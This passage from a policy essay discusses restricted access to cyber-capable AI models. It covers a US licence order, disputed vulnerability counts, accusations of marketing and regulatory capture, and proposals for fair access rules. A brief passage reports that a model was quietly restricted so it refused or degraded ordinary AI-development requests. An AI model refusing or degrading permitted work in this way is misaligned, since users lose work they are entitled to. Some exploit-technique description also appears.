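The government would probably reply that distillation lets users copy a model's abilities from its answers, as Anthropic itself has accused Chinese companies of doing. The Harvard essay compares this to ordinary software, whose users can sometimes reconstruct the source code from the program they run. Even so, the rules do not treat giving a foreign person the finished program as this kind of export.

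In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) considers the government's authority plausible but the facts unclear. He suggests another theory, that an individual answer could be controlled technology if someone needed it to develop a controlled item. This would avoid the dispute over release, because the user clearly receives the answer. But the letter controlled the two models and did not identify any such answers. The order's legal basis was strongest for foreign employees of Anthropic who worked directly with the weights.

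Other laws would have been no easier to use. The president can restrict transactions in a national emergency, but the threat must come largely from abroad, and Congress has exempted informational materials. The Defense Production Act is better suited to directing production than to withdrawing a product. No agency can recall an AI model the way regulators can recall a drug. Export law gave the department no obvious power over Americans who used the model in the United States.

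A legal technology company sued on 23 June, arguing that access to a hosted model is not a release. The department withdrew the order a week later, which may leave the court with nothing to decide. The government could then use the same legal theory again without a judge having ruled on it.

### How access came back

The department relaxed the order in two stages. On 26 June it let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. More than 100 companies and institutions were on the approved list, according to Reuters' source, and many were Glasswing members. These organisations and Anthropic no longer needed a licence for their foreign employees, but everyone else still did.

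For four days, only those on the government's list could use the model. John Coleman of the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free speech organisation, complained to Reuters that "no one knows how these companies are picked and why everyone else is excluded".

On 30 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement, and Fable 5 returned the next day. According to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane, Anthropic had committed in return to look for and address security risks, work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and report malicious activity. Anthropic also trained a filter that blocked the disputed technique in more than 99% of cases, and offered the government access to new models before their release.

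Lutnick reserved the right to impose the licence requirement again if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. He gave no criteria and no procedure for notice or appeal. The full terms are not public, so a hospital that relies on the model cannot tell how close Anthropic might be to breaking them. In a letter on 18 June, members of the House of Representatives had already asked the department which criteria it would use and who would decide (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and were not required to (S&P Global, 2026).

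### Voluntary rules in Washington and a plan in Brussels

On 2 June, ten days before the order, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary framework for advanced models. Developers could give the government up to 30 days of access before a release, and officials had 60 days to develop a classified test to decide which models the framework covers. The executive order explicitly disclaimed any mandatory licensing. The letter to Anthropic did not formally break that promise, because it relied on a separate law. But it made the framework look less voluntary, because developers that decline to take part now know that the government can require a licence within hours.

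A voluntary framework can still be useful because it gives officials time to find a weakness before the model is public and lets the developer fix it without a recall. Anthropic said in June that the government should go further and be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent statutory process based on technical facts. Such a law might also protect excluded customers if it required officials to give reasons.

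The European Commission presented its own Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence on 7 July. It contains no new legislation, and two of its nine measures directly concern access. The Commission will work with ENISA on a European blueprint for structured access, meant to help public and private organisations obtain advanced models. ENISA and the Commission's research centre will also build a secure platform for testing AI, due by the end of 2026. According to ICT Business' *EC Presents EU Action Plan on Cybersecurity and AI*, the platform will include simulated environments. Bertuzzi (2026) judged in Euronews that Brussels had little to offer beyond recommendations and an attempt to negotiate early access with American companies.

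That criticism is fair, but a test platform could remove one obstacle to negotiation. A developer might be more willing to admit European testers if they worked in a secure environment it had already examined, and the EU would not have to agree on new security arrangements for each model.

Since 2 August the European Commission has been able to use the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, to demand access to models and order developers to reduce risks. It has not said whether this power influenced Anthropic's decision to admit ENISA. The power is for checking whether a model complies with the law, so it would not entitle a Polish hospital or a Spanish bank to use the model on its own systems.

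As of early December, no publicly known agreement guarantees allied defenders access to restricted American models. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* recommends common access standards among allies and a transatlantic working group to settle disputes over export controls. It argues that no credible system of controls can work without Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea, because they control important parts of the chip supply. That gives the allies some bargaining power, but using it would take years, and a restricted model may be out of date within months.

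For now, access depends on separate deals. OpenAI supplies NATO's communications agency and several European cyber agencies. Carlson said that Anthropic wanted the "five eye community", the intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, to have all its tools. That is one company's stated intent, and Britain's experience with Mythos 5.1 shows that members are not guaranteed the newest model. India, which belongs to neither NATO nor the Five Eyes, gained access for its national cyber agency.

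Anthropic's published requirements for its three tiers do not include nationality, so a Portuguese bug bounty hunter can apply for Defense Access. This has probably widened foreign access to the lower tiers more than any agreement between governments, but Anthropic or the US government can reverse it at short notice.

### Allies and everybody else

Governments have sensible reasons to admit allies before other countries. American and European cyber agencies have spent years running joint operations and responding together to attacks by other states, so they know which partners can keep a secret. If an approved user in an allied country abuses the model, the police there are more likely to help. Allies also defend the same networks. An attacker who shuts down a Dutch port can disrupt American military supplies as well as European trade.

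These reasons do not make every ally trustworthy. Greece, Hungary, Italy and Poland all belong to both NATO and the EU, and all have had spyware scandals. Being an ally is stronger evidence that a government will not pass a model to Russia or China than that it will not use the model against its own journalists.

Some of the harm from favouring allies falls on the allies themselves, because they depend on software maintained elsewhere. Suppose a hospital in Germany, an allied country, uses 100 programs with two undiscovered serious flaws each. Maintainers in allied countries are responsible for 80 of the programs, and maintainers elsewhere for the other 20. If only the allied maintainers have access to the model, and it lets them remove three quarters of their flaws, 40 of the 160 flaws in their programs remain. All 40 flaws in the other 20 programs also remain, so those programs contain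 half of the hospital's remaining flaws.

The example overstates the problem for open-source software, which Anthropic's free scans could cover even if the maintainer lives in Brazil or Vietnam. It is more realistic for commercial products whose code only the manufacturer holds, such as routers and industrial controllers. If the manufacturer cannot use the model or will not let an approved company scan its code, its customers in allied countries have to wait for someone to find the flaws without access to the code.

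Defenders elsewhere lose the most. A water company in Kenya may run the same controllers as one in Ohio, but it has no access to the model and no alliance through which to ask for it. The head start doesn't protect it until a patch arrives, and attackers who cannot break into a well-defended American company may attack it instead.

Excluded countries can also turn to other suppliers. The German Marshall Fund cites reports that the June restrictions encouraged AI development elsewhere, particularly in Asia. CEPA, a foreign-policy think tank in Washington, argued that the order hurt defenders and angered Europeans while Chinese competitors gained ground. An 18-day interruption cannot have changed the models much, because they take months to build. It could have changed what customers bought, but neither organisation measured this.

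## The charge of marketing and regulatory positioning

Anthropic and OpenAI describe their access programmes as safety measures. Critics suspect other motives, and they make three accusations that often get mixed together:

- Refusing to sell a model advertises its power.
- The refusal hides a shortage of computing capacity, or a plan for selling the model.
- Warnings about danger help the developer win rules that burden its rivals, especially those that publish open models.

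Any one of these could be true without the others, and each needs different evidence.

### Withholding as advertising

Low (2026) accepts on his blog that Anthropic's models are excellent but calls it clever marketing to tell customers that a product is too strong for them. OpenAI's Sam Altman called the restricted release of Mythos Preview "fear-based marketing", according to *OpenAI Rolls Out GPT-5.5-Cyber to Vetted Defenders* (2026) on Machine Herald, an automated news site. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, told the Guardian that the model's capabilities were not "substantiated". Claw Times's summary of the Guardian article also quotes the AI researcher Gary Marcus, who thinks Anthropic's chief executive exaggerates in the same way as Altman.

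Altman's criticism was awkward because OpenAI also restricted access to its cyber tools. It had limited some of them since February, and about a month after his remark it released GPT-5.5-Cyber only to vetted defenders.

Tests can settle whether Khlaaf's doubt was justified. If Anthropic exaggerated, outside testers should find Mythos Preview little better than models already on sale, and cheaper models should be able to repeat its best results. If Anthropic did not exaggerate, testers should find a large improvement, and software makers should be fixing many more flaws. These tests cannot refute Low's charge, because a company can also advertise a real ability by withholding it.

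### Tests by outsiders

Outside testers found a large improvement. In its May update on Glasswing, Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated attacks from start to finish. AISI is the most credible of the testers because it is a government body with no model to sell. However, at least one of its simulated networks was small and poorly defended. XBOW, a security testing platform, called the model a "significant step up over all existing models" on its test of web exploits. Mythos Preview also scored highest on ExploitBench and a similar academic test, ExploitGym, but Anthropic had supported the development of both.

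While testing Mythos Preview, Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with Anthropic's older Claude Opus 4.6. This result is useful because Mozilla had to repair what the model found, and a browser maker has little reason to fix flaws that aren't real. However, the comparison doesn't separate the effect of a better model from that of a more experienced team and perhaps a larger number of scans. Running both models on the same version with the same budget would do that.

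Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, including 400 of high or critical severity, and its staff thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers. Anthropic chose which partners' results to publish, so less impressive results may be missing.

Mythos Preview's lead was short. On 7 May, Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026) reported that GPT-5.5 had performed nearly as well as Mythos Preview in recent tests of finding and exploiting flaws, with Mythos narrowly ahead in one major test. This confirmed Anthropic's warning that others would soon have similar models, and weakened any suggestion that only Anthropic could build one.

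### Repeating the findings with small models

Sceptics' favourite evidence came from Aisle, the company that reproduced some of Anthropic's showcase findings with cheap models. One was a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD that gave an attacker complete control of a machine over the network. Fort's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* explains that Aisle cut out the faulty function, told eight models that it handled data from the network, and asked them to look for security problems. All eight found the flaw, including one that cost $0.11 per million tokens. The 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw was harder. One small model worked out the whole problem, another worked out part of it, and the other six failed.

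*Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists Marcus, the security expert Bruce Schneier and the writer Cal Newport among those who quoted this result. It objects that the models had very detailed help, including being told which code to examine and what kinds of bug to consider. Mythos Preview had to find the function among a great many others. Fort acknowledges that his tests did not cover that search.

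A reader then noticed that one of the models also reported a flaw in the repaired version of the FreeBSD function. Aisle ran six models three times each on both versions. All 18 answers about the faulty code were correct, but only six of the 18 about the repaired code were. Models that called every function dangerous would also have been right all 18 times on the faulty code.

False alarms on this scale would make such a model almost useless by itself. If a program had 10,000 functions, ten of them faulty, and the model flagged all ten along with two thirds of the rest, a reviewer would get 6,670 warnings, only ten of them real. The two-thirds rate comes from a single function and from prompts that invited suspicion, so the true rate may be much lower.

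Fort answers that a good system around the model can remove the false alarms, and Aisle built one. Aisle's *System Over Model* reports that this system repeatedly detected the FreeBSD flaw with very small models and found new flaws that FreeBSD's maintainers confirmed. The blogger clearbluejar, in *System Over Model, Tested*, ran the same software with two open models on about 50 files. Both seemed to miss the flaw at first, although a repeat run made this less clear. Cheap models can therefore find some of these flaws, but not yet reliably. Aisle sells a product that competes with Anthropic's, so it gains from the argument that the system matters more than the model.

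The small models did worse at exploits. Mythos Preview's full attack on FreeBSD needed more than 1,000 bytes, but the flaw left room for about 304, so Mythos Preview delivered the attack in 15 pieces. When asked how they would solve the problem, none of the small models thought of this, though several proposed shorter attacks that Aisle did not test. Fort thinks this kind of inventiveness is what really sets Mythos-class models apart. Khlaaf's doubt is therefore wrong about exploits, but the launch made finding flaws look more exclusive than it was.

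### What the vulnerability counts can support

Anthropic's large totals cannot settle the argument, because outsiders have checked only a small part of them.

| Count | Who counted | Who checked | Known fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10,000 high or critical flaws, by 22 May | Anthropic and about 50 partners | No outside check published | Not published |
| At least 129,000 "verified" flaws, April to July | 33 organisations that answered a survey | Apparently the organisations themselves | More than 9,300 patches |
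| 37,966 possible flaws in open-source code, by 2 November | Anthropic | Outside firms reviewed 6,376 | 629 |

Anthropic's May update attributed the 10,000 flaws to Anthropic and its partners in one place and to the partners alone in another. Outside checking covered only the open-source scans, where Mythos Preview had rated 6,202 of its findings as high or critical. Six independent security firms, and occasionally Anthropic, examined 1,752 of these. They judged 1,587 (90.6%) to be real flaws, but only 1,094 (62.4%) to be high or critical. Anthropic fairly used the lower rate to estimate that nearly 3,900 of the 6,202 were high or critical, though this assumes that the 1,752 were typical of the rest.

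If the partners' ratings were equally generous, about 6,200 of their 10,000 flaws would be high or critical. But some partners may have reassessed the severity before reporting, in which case this reduction would be unnecessary.

Press reports of the October figure do not define "verified". It could mean that an engineer reproduced the flaw, that an automated test confirmed it, or that a product team accepted it as something to fix. The reports also do not say whether a partner that found one faulty library in 50 of its products counted one flaw or 50. The 33 organisations averaged about 3,900 flaws each, so small differences in the rules could change the total by tens of thousands.

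Anthropic expects the true total to be at least five times the reported one. With about 200 partners, the total would be roughly five times as high if those that did not answer the survey had found nearly 80% as many flaws each as those that did. That assumption is generous, since organisations with good results have more reason to respond, and many partners joined only in June. If the others found half as many each, the total would be about 3.5 times the reported one, or 455,000.

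The number of fixes is even less certain. *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti*, an Italian report by Punto Informatico on the October announcement, puts it at more than 9,300 patches. That is about 7% of the roughly 135,000 flaws found, but the true share could be much higher because most of the surveyed partners did not disclose their patches.

### The dispute over the public ledger

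Anthropic also publishes a ledger of its own open-source findings. The most persistent sceptic is Patrick Garrity, a researcher at VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data. In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), he recalls that the lack of evidence at the launch made him wonder whether Glasswing was an "overhyped marketing campaign". He counted 37,966 findings by November, of which 217 (0.6%) were marked as fixed.

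KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German check of his analysis against Anthropic's dashboard, found his numbers correct but his reading of them too harsh. By Anthropic's count, maintainers had released fixes for 629 flaws, including some where they never replied to the report. Most of the 37,966 findings had never reached a maintainer, so nobody could have fixed them. Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 projects, and 629 fixes would be 12% of those. Many of the reports were recent. In September, Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026) counted 2,096 flaws reported to maintainers but not marked fixed. By November there were 4,866, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*.

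Garrity's criticism of the findings' quality is better supported. Anthropic gives a true-positive rate of 94.2%, but that covers only the 6,376 findings that outside firms reviewed, about 17% of the total. The rate also counts as valid any duplicates and flaws that maintainers decline to fix. Garrity cites an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5% of a set of findings as critical or high, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%.

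Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data transfer tool curl, had a worse experience than the 94.2% suggests. He wrote in May that Mythos had reported five "confirmed" flaws, but only one, of low severity, remained after hours of checking. Of 34 published reports from a later Anthropic series, his project rejected 19, confirmed six as low-severity flaws and had yet to assess nine. Only 24% of the assessed reports were real. Curl is an unusually hard test, because Aisle and others had already searched it with AI. Other projects now receive unchecked reports too. By October, Anthropic had sent nearly 5,000 of them to maintainers who had asked for every report.

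Garrity also found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 published flaws he could attribute to Anthropic. This is weak evidence that the danger was invented, since a programme that fixes flaws before criminals learn of them should lead to few attacks. The rate is also close to normal. Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that VulnCheck counted 14 exploited flaws among the 1,061 that AI discovered in the first half of 2026, about the same share as for all flaws.

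The 442 published flaws, about 0.5% of the year's total, also understate what members found, because a company that repairs its own product does not have to credit Anthropic. Together, the 13 large members that Mosk studied disclosed nearly 470 more flaws per month after the launch than before it, which is more than Garrity could attribute to Anthropic in seven months.

### The comparison with GPT-2

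Low compares Mythos with GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI published only a small version at first, because it feared people would use the full model for fake news, spam and impersonation. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November. By then two researchers, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, had published their own copy of similar size. OpenAI said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

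Critics remember the episode as a false alarm that brought OpenAI a lot of publicity. Defenders reply that the staged release went as it should, allowing time to look for misuse before a full release when little appeared. Neither side can prove its case, because nobody knows what would have happened if OpenAI had released everything in February.

GPT-2 is a useful precedent for the publicity around Mythos Preview, but a poor guide to the model's danger. In 2019 OpenAI was predicting how people might use convincing text, which nobody could measure beforehand. In 2026 Mozilla could count the flaws it repaired, and AISI could watch Mythos Preview take over a simulated network. Unlike GPT-2, Mythos Preview also had paying partners, so Anthropic could earn money from it while withholding it from the public. The commercial motive therefore deserves more attention this time.

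### Computing capacity and sales

Some observers suspect that Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview because it could not serve many customers. An estimate in *Claude Mythos 3 Capabilities and Additions*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, supports this possibility. The launch price was five times that of Claude Opus 4, which a commentator there thinks might have reflected the real cost of running such a large model on the available hardware. The commentator thinks this cost could fall to twice that of Opus 4 by the end of 2026 as better chips arrive. By late November Anthropic was charging about 1.6 times the Opus 4 price for a Mythos model. That fits the forecast, although a more efficient model or stronger competition could also explain the lower price.

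If Anthropic restricted access mainly because it lacked capacity, one would expect it to limit how much each customer could use and relax the limits as chips arrived. If the main reason was safety, it should have limited what customers could do, even when it had capacity to spare. The April launch fits both explanations, because Anthropic admitted only about 50 organisations, which made the model both scarce and controlled.

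On 9 June Anthropic put Fable 5, a Mythos-class model with safeguards, on general sale, about two months after deeming the original too dangerous, according to Nolan's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (2026). Anthropic evidently had enough computing capacity for a general release by then, yet it still blocked cyber work for ordinary users. A shortage of capacity may have encouraged caution in April, but it cannot explain why approved testers can use the same model for work that ordinary customers cannot.

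Critics can point out that Anthropic wrote on 22 May that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough for such a release, and that it released Fable 5 only 18 days later. Anthropic may have finished the filter in that time, or found that a crude filter was good enough to sell if it blocked most cyber requests. Either way, a filtered version for general use seems to have been closer in May than the announcement suggested.

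The evidence for a sales strategy is stronger, partly because the developers make little effort to hide it. In June, Axios described selective access as a way for AI companies to control their most capable cyber models "while still commercializing them". At the launch, Anthropic offered free credits followed by a paid price, a common way to attract customers to a new product. By August, it had also put Mythos 5 into its own code scanner.

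Anthropic turned away organisations that spent two months lobbying to buy, which a company interested only in sales would not have done. It also gave money to open-source bodies that will never be large customers. Anthropic most likely restricted the model for safety reasons and designed the restricted version so that it would still earn money.

### What the timing proves

Several announcements came at convenient moments for Anthropic. Low notes that the company was much discussed at an AI conference in San Francisco soon after the launch. On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations to Glasswing, a week before Fable 5 went on sale and around the time it filed for a stock-market listing. A company seeking investors benefits from headlines about how powerful its model is.

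But fast-growing companies nearly always have some commercial event close in time to any announcement. Suppose Anthropic had a funding round, a large contract, a product launch or a financial filing in 20 of the 52 weeks of a year, and made four safety announcements in weeks chosen at random. The chance that at least one announcement would fall in the same week as a commercial event is 1 − (32/52)⁴, or about 86%. Critics who also count the weeks on either side will almost always find a match.

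Internal evidence would be much stronger. An email postponing a finished programme until after an investor meeting would support the charge, as would advice from safety staff that the model was ready for general release. Neither has become public. The known history slightly favours Anthropic. Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* reports that a draft announcement, leaked by accident two weeks before the launch, already warned that such models could outpace defenders. So the company did not invent the warning at the last moment, although a draft announcement is itself publicity material.

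### Rules that favour the developer

The accusation of regulatory self-interest predates the access programmes. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of pursuing regulatory capture through fear-mongering, or trying to frighten officials into writing rules that suited it. The next month the AI researcher Yann LeCun made a similar charge after Anthropic reported a cyber attack in which the attackers had used Claude. He thought such reports would lead to rules that eliminated open models.

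A developer seeking this result would probably favour rules that treat its own kind of release as the safe kind, and oppose rules that cost it as much as its rivals. A developer without this motive would probably accept regulatory costs itself and support sparing smaller companies. Anthropic's and OpenAI's positions do not fully fit either description.

| Proposed rule | Who supported it | What an access programme would earn | Effect on open models |
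|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, which makes the largest developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents | Anthropic, September 2025 | Something to describe in the plan, but no exemption | The same duties for large developers, open or closed |
| Federal policy based on voluntary cooperation, with relief from state laws | OpenAI, March 2025 | Evidence that voluntary measures are enough | Few new duties |
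| A power for government to block unsafe releases | Anthropic, June 2026 | Possibly permission to sell a dangerous model to vetted users | Potentially severe |

Most of the support for the charge comes from the last rule. A company with identity checks, tiers and monitoring could tell officials that only approved people would reach the dangerous functions, which a company that publishes its weights could not promise. If officials judged releases by control over users, Anthropic's programme would become a large advantage and most of the powerful open models would fail. The transparent process that Anthropic wants might limit this effect, depending on how the law is worded.

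The rule would also cover Anthropic's own models. The company learned how damaging this could be in June, when the government's order took its two best models offline even though Anthropic vetted customers through the strictest access programme in the industry. No American law yet treats an access programme as compliance, so the regulatory advantage is still only a possibility.

The timing of Anthropic's lobbying also counts in its favour. It endorsed SB 53 seven months before Glasswing began, so its support for regulation did not originate with the programme. OpenAI's record on open models is mixed. In the same 2025 submission, it called the Chinese developer DeepSeek state-controlled and suggested restricting models made in China, but it has since published open models itself, two of which Aisle used in its tests.

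Developers have still used their programmes to argue for policy. In the Glasswing announcement, Anthropic presented the model's abilities as another reason for the United States and its allies to keep a decisive lead in AI. OpenAI published a policy plan, *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age*, about a week before releasing GPT-5.5-Cyber, and linked the two in *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber*. The plan's theme was wide access to AI for defence, which suits a company that sells such access.

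Government business may be worth more to both companies than any rule. Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* describes a presidential memo that ordered national security agencies to buy new AI tools quickly and to set up, by October, a partnership with frontier AI companies to share threat intelligence and test AI systems together. A developer that already vets security customers and briefs officials is well placed for this work. Yet Anthropic had risked this kind of business in February by refusing the Pentagon's demands, which a company concerned only with government favour would not have done.

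Anthropic also showed in June that it could hinder rivals without the help of any law, when it quietly weakened Fable 5 for AI development work. Dean Ball, an AI policy analyst, called this "shockingly hostile", according to the newsletter article *Behold Mythos!*. Anthropic then changed the restriction so that the model refuses such requests or passes them to a weaker model, and tells the user. The episode gives rivals reason to examine Anthropic's safety restrictions closely.

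### The developers' reply

Anthropic answers that it always meant to offer Mythos-class models widely once it had safeguards, and it did so within about two months. It also suggested at the launch that an independent body might eventually be better suited to run the work. A company trying to keep control would be unlikely to propose that, though Anthropic was still running its own programme in early December.

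Some outsiders agree that the restriction was needed. Alex Stamos, formerly head of security at Facebook, told Platformer that Glasswing was "really necessary" because open models would catch up in finding bugs within about six months. The article's author disclosed that his fiancé works at Anthropic. Stamos is a senior manager at a cybersecurity firm, which also benefits from fear of attacks.

A programme can be both self-interested and useful. A water company whose supplier repairs a flaw is safer whether the developer wanted to protect the company, attract investors or impress legislators. The motive matters mainly because it helps predict what a developer will do when publicity and protection require different things. For example, finding a flaw makes news immediately, while repairing it is slow and usually falls to someone else.

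Anthropic's announcements show some of this bias. Its October headline was the number of flaws found, and the much smaller number of patches received far less attention. But Anthropic also publishes the ledger that Garrity used to criticise it, which includes duplicates, withdrawn reports and unfixed flaws. A company interested only in publicity would have had little reason to publish those numbers.

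## Rules for allocating access and ending it

A developer with mixed motives can still run a fair programme if applicants learn why it refused them, can challenge the decision and can see whom it admitted. Policy researchers and software makers proposed several such rules in 2026, and the developers already follow parts of some of them. An invented case shows what each rule would change. A company with 12 employees makes the software that 60 small hospitals use to order medicines. It applies for access to a restricted cyber model to search its own code for flaws, and the model's developer refuses.

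### Criteria and reasons

In *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, Louise Marie Hurel accepts that developers may sort users into tiers, but asks who sets the tiers, on what published criteria, and what an excluded applicant can do about it. Vaibhav Garg of the internet provider Comcast similarly called for "a public and transparent and well-coordinated process" at a panel in June, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Gatekeeping by AI Frontier Labs Could Leave Critical Infrastructure Exposed* (2026).

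The hospital vendor could compare its documents with Anthropic's published requirements and reapply after seven days. But Anthropic promises applicants only a decision or a request for more information, not an explanation for a refusal. OpenAI says its support staff cannot override a failed identity check or give details about why it failed.

In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a security researcher wrote that Anthropic had verified him instantly, while OpenAI's system kept telling him to retry and then rejected him with the same message. A teammate got access after a few tries on different devices. The researcher guessed that first applying through the route for organisations had caused the problem. The staff member who replied could not say whether this was the cause, and said the process did not support "retries or appeals".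 Nobody confirmed a fault, and OpenAI now lets some applicants try again.

The hospital vendor can use the reason for a refusal to decide what to do next. If it applied from the wrong account, it can correct that the same afternoon. If it lacks a security certificate, it has to buy an audit. If the developer fears that somebody could divert the model, no document will help, and the vendor should look for another way to get its code examined.

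A developer can explain its access decisions without helping impostors if it chooses each reason from a short list of categories. An impostor learns little from "we could not confirm your identity", and an honest applicant can act on "your login controls are too weak".

### An appeal to somebody else

Neither company's published guidance includes an appeal to anyone outside the company. If the hospital vendor reapplies, its request returns to the company that refused it, which may repeat its mistake.

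OpenAI has admitted one such mistake, in which it removed some individuals' access to the Blue tier because of a technical fault in its verification process. It apologised and told them to reapply under its current rules, but did not guarantee that they would regain access. In *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue*, one user reports that he reapplied and was then told he might be ineligible. Support staff said they could not restore his earlier result.

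In *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, criticised the US government's June order. He said a proper decision to switch off a model would need a stated threshold, a written reason, a way to contest the decision and independent checks. The same requirements would suit a private company's refusal to grant access.

An outside reviewer could decide within two weeks whether the developer had applied its published criteria to the hospital vendor as it had to other applicants, without reassessing how dangerous the model is. Suppose a developer refuses 2,000 applicants a year, 100 of them by mistake, and 300 appeal, including 60 of those refused by mistake. Reviewing the appeals at four hours each would take 1,200 hours, less than one person's working year. If the reviewer corrected all 60 mistakes but wrongly reversed 2% of the other 240 refusals,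 it would let in about five unsuitable applicants.

Those five are a drawback, and the reviewer would also hold sensitive applications that could leak. For the most dangerous functions, a developer might reasonably let the reviewer only send a case back for a second look. An appeal would not help the hospital vendor if the developer was right to refuse it for weak security.

### End dates

An end date can apply to one customer's approval or to the restriction on the model.

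Approvals should lapse because companies change owners, staff and security practices after a developer has checked them. OpenAI already enforces a similar condition. Individuals had until 1 October to register a physical security key and turn on stronger account protection, and they can lose approval if they later remove either. A yearly review would go further by making the launch partners show again why they need access that the hospital vendor cannot get. It should include a grace period so that nobody loses access to the model halfway through a repair.

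Developers should widen access to a restricted model before attackers get an equivalent. Ee and Kraprayoon (2026), in *Beyond Glasswing*, write that open models have trailed the best closed ones by about eight months, slightly longer than AISI's estimate of four to seven. Suppose the gap is six months. If the developer widens access after six months, the hospital vendor gets the model on the same day attackers get an equivalent. If the developer widens access after three months, the vendor has a head start of about 90 days. Organisations that Verizon studied took a median of 43 days to finish patching. At that pace, the vendor would have about 47 days to find the flaws and to write and test the repairs.

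A fixed date could also mean releasing a dangerous function before the flaws it exploits are patched. The developer should be able to postpone the date if it publishes its reason and a new date. It could set separate dates for finding flaws and for writing exploits, since open models are catching up faster at finding flaws.

### Reserved places

Without reserved places, a programme that values security maturity will tend to fill up with large companies. Ee and Kraprayoon suggest giving priority either to companies with many customers, such as cloud and managed security providers, or to organisations whose failure would do the most damage, particularly in energy, water, transport and communications. They point out that hospitals, utilities and port authorities often hold sensitive data or run critical systems but have long spent too little on security.

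The hospital vendor does badly under either approach because it has only 60 customers and is not itself a hospital. It also does not fit neatly into the groups named in OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits*, which invites critical infrastructure organisations, nonprofits and open-source maintainers to express interest but guarantees them nothing. Eligibility for reserved places should therefore depend on who relies on the applicant's software as well as on what kind of organisation the applicant is.

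A developer could reserve 100 of 1,000 places for maintainers, small operators and their suppliers, require a minimum level of security, and draw lots if more than 100 applicants qualify. If 400 qualified, a hospital vendor among them would have a one in four chance. A lottery is crude, but it removes the advantage of knowing someone at the developer.

A place in an access programme may be of little use to a company with nobody to check the findings. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt, in *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, add that Mythos costs roughly 25 times as much to run as smaller models. A reserved place in a managed service, where somebody else runs the scan, would suit many small applicants better. Governments can also fund tools for them. ARPA-H, a US health research agency, is spending more than $40 million on automated systems for finding and patching flaws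 in hospitals, and one of its teams is building simulated hospitals to test them in.

### Disclosing who has access

A hospital vendor cannot tell whether a developer treated it unfairly unless it knows how the developer treated other applicants. Every three months, the developer could publish how many organisations it had approved and refused, by size, sector and country, and the reasons it gave. If it approved 70% of large firms and 20% of small ones, weaker security at the small firms might explain the difference, so the reasons matter as much as the totals.

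Whether to publish names is a harder question. A full list would show favouritism more clearly than statistics, but thieves could use it to choose which accounts to steal, much as fraudsters could use the InfraGard list to choose whom to impersonate. Publishing the names of organisations after six months, and never those of individuals, would give up some of the protection that secrecy gives but provide a useful check on favouritism. If a rival of the hospital vendor had held access all along, its name would then appear on the list.

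### Who should decide

Each developer currently decides who gets access, and the results differ widely. The Next Web's *Anthropic's Mythos is moving between governments faster than regulators can agree* contrasted the roughly 50 organisations Anthropic admitted with the thousands of vetted defenders OpenAI admitted, though OpenAI's model was less capable at finding flaws.

| Who decides | What it knows | Whom it might favour | Who can hold it to account |
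|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | What the model can do and how customers use it | Large customers, product partners, firms that already have audits | Customers, the press and, in a few cases, courts |
| Government agency | Secret intelligence on attackers, and which services depend on which systems | Its own agencies, contractors, citizens and political friends | Legislators and courts, if it decides openly |
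| Industry body | Its members' systems and staff | Members that pay the most | Its members, but hardly anyone outside |
| Several together | All of this, if they share it | Whichever of them dominates | Nobody in particular, unless each has a stated duty |

Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt argue for more government involvement. They say developers design their programmes without a full view of the threats, and that federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure seem less involved than technology firms. They want the White House to negotiate access agreements with developers that cover both current and future models. The hospital vendor could benefit if officials put hospital software on the priority list, but federal agencies and contractors would probably come first.

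The June order is the main evidence against a government allocator. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* warns that officials can use measures against AI risk as political leverage over companies. Hurel objects more to secrecy than to state involvement. She contrasts the American framework, which relies on a classified threshold, with the EU's AI Act, which sets out in public law when officials may demand access to a model. She also argues that without a common standard, each developer has to negotiate with its government alone and is therefore easier to pressure.

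An industry body would know more about hospitals than a developer or the White House. But its members might include a hospital vendor's competitors and not the vendor itself. If those competitors voted on the vendor's application for access, they could also break competition law.

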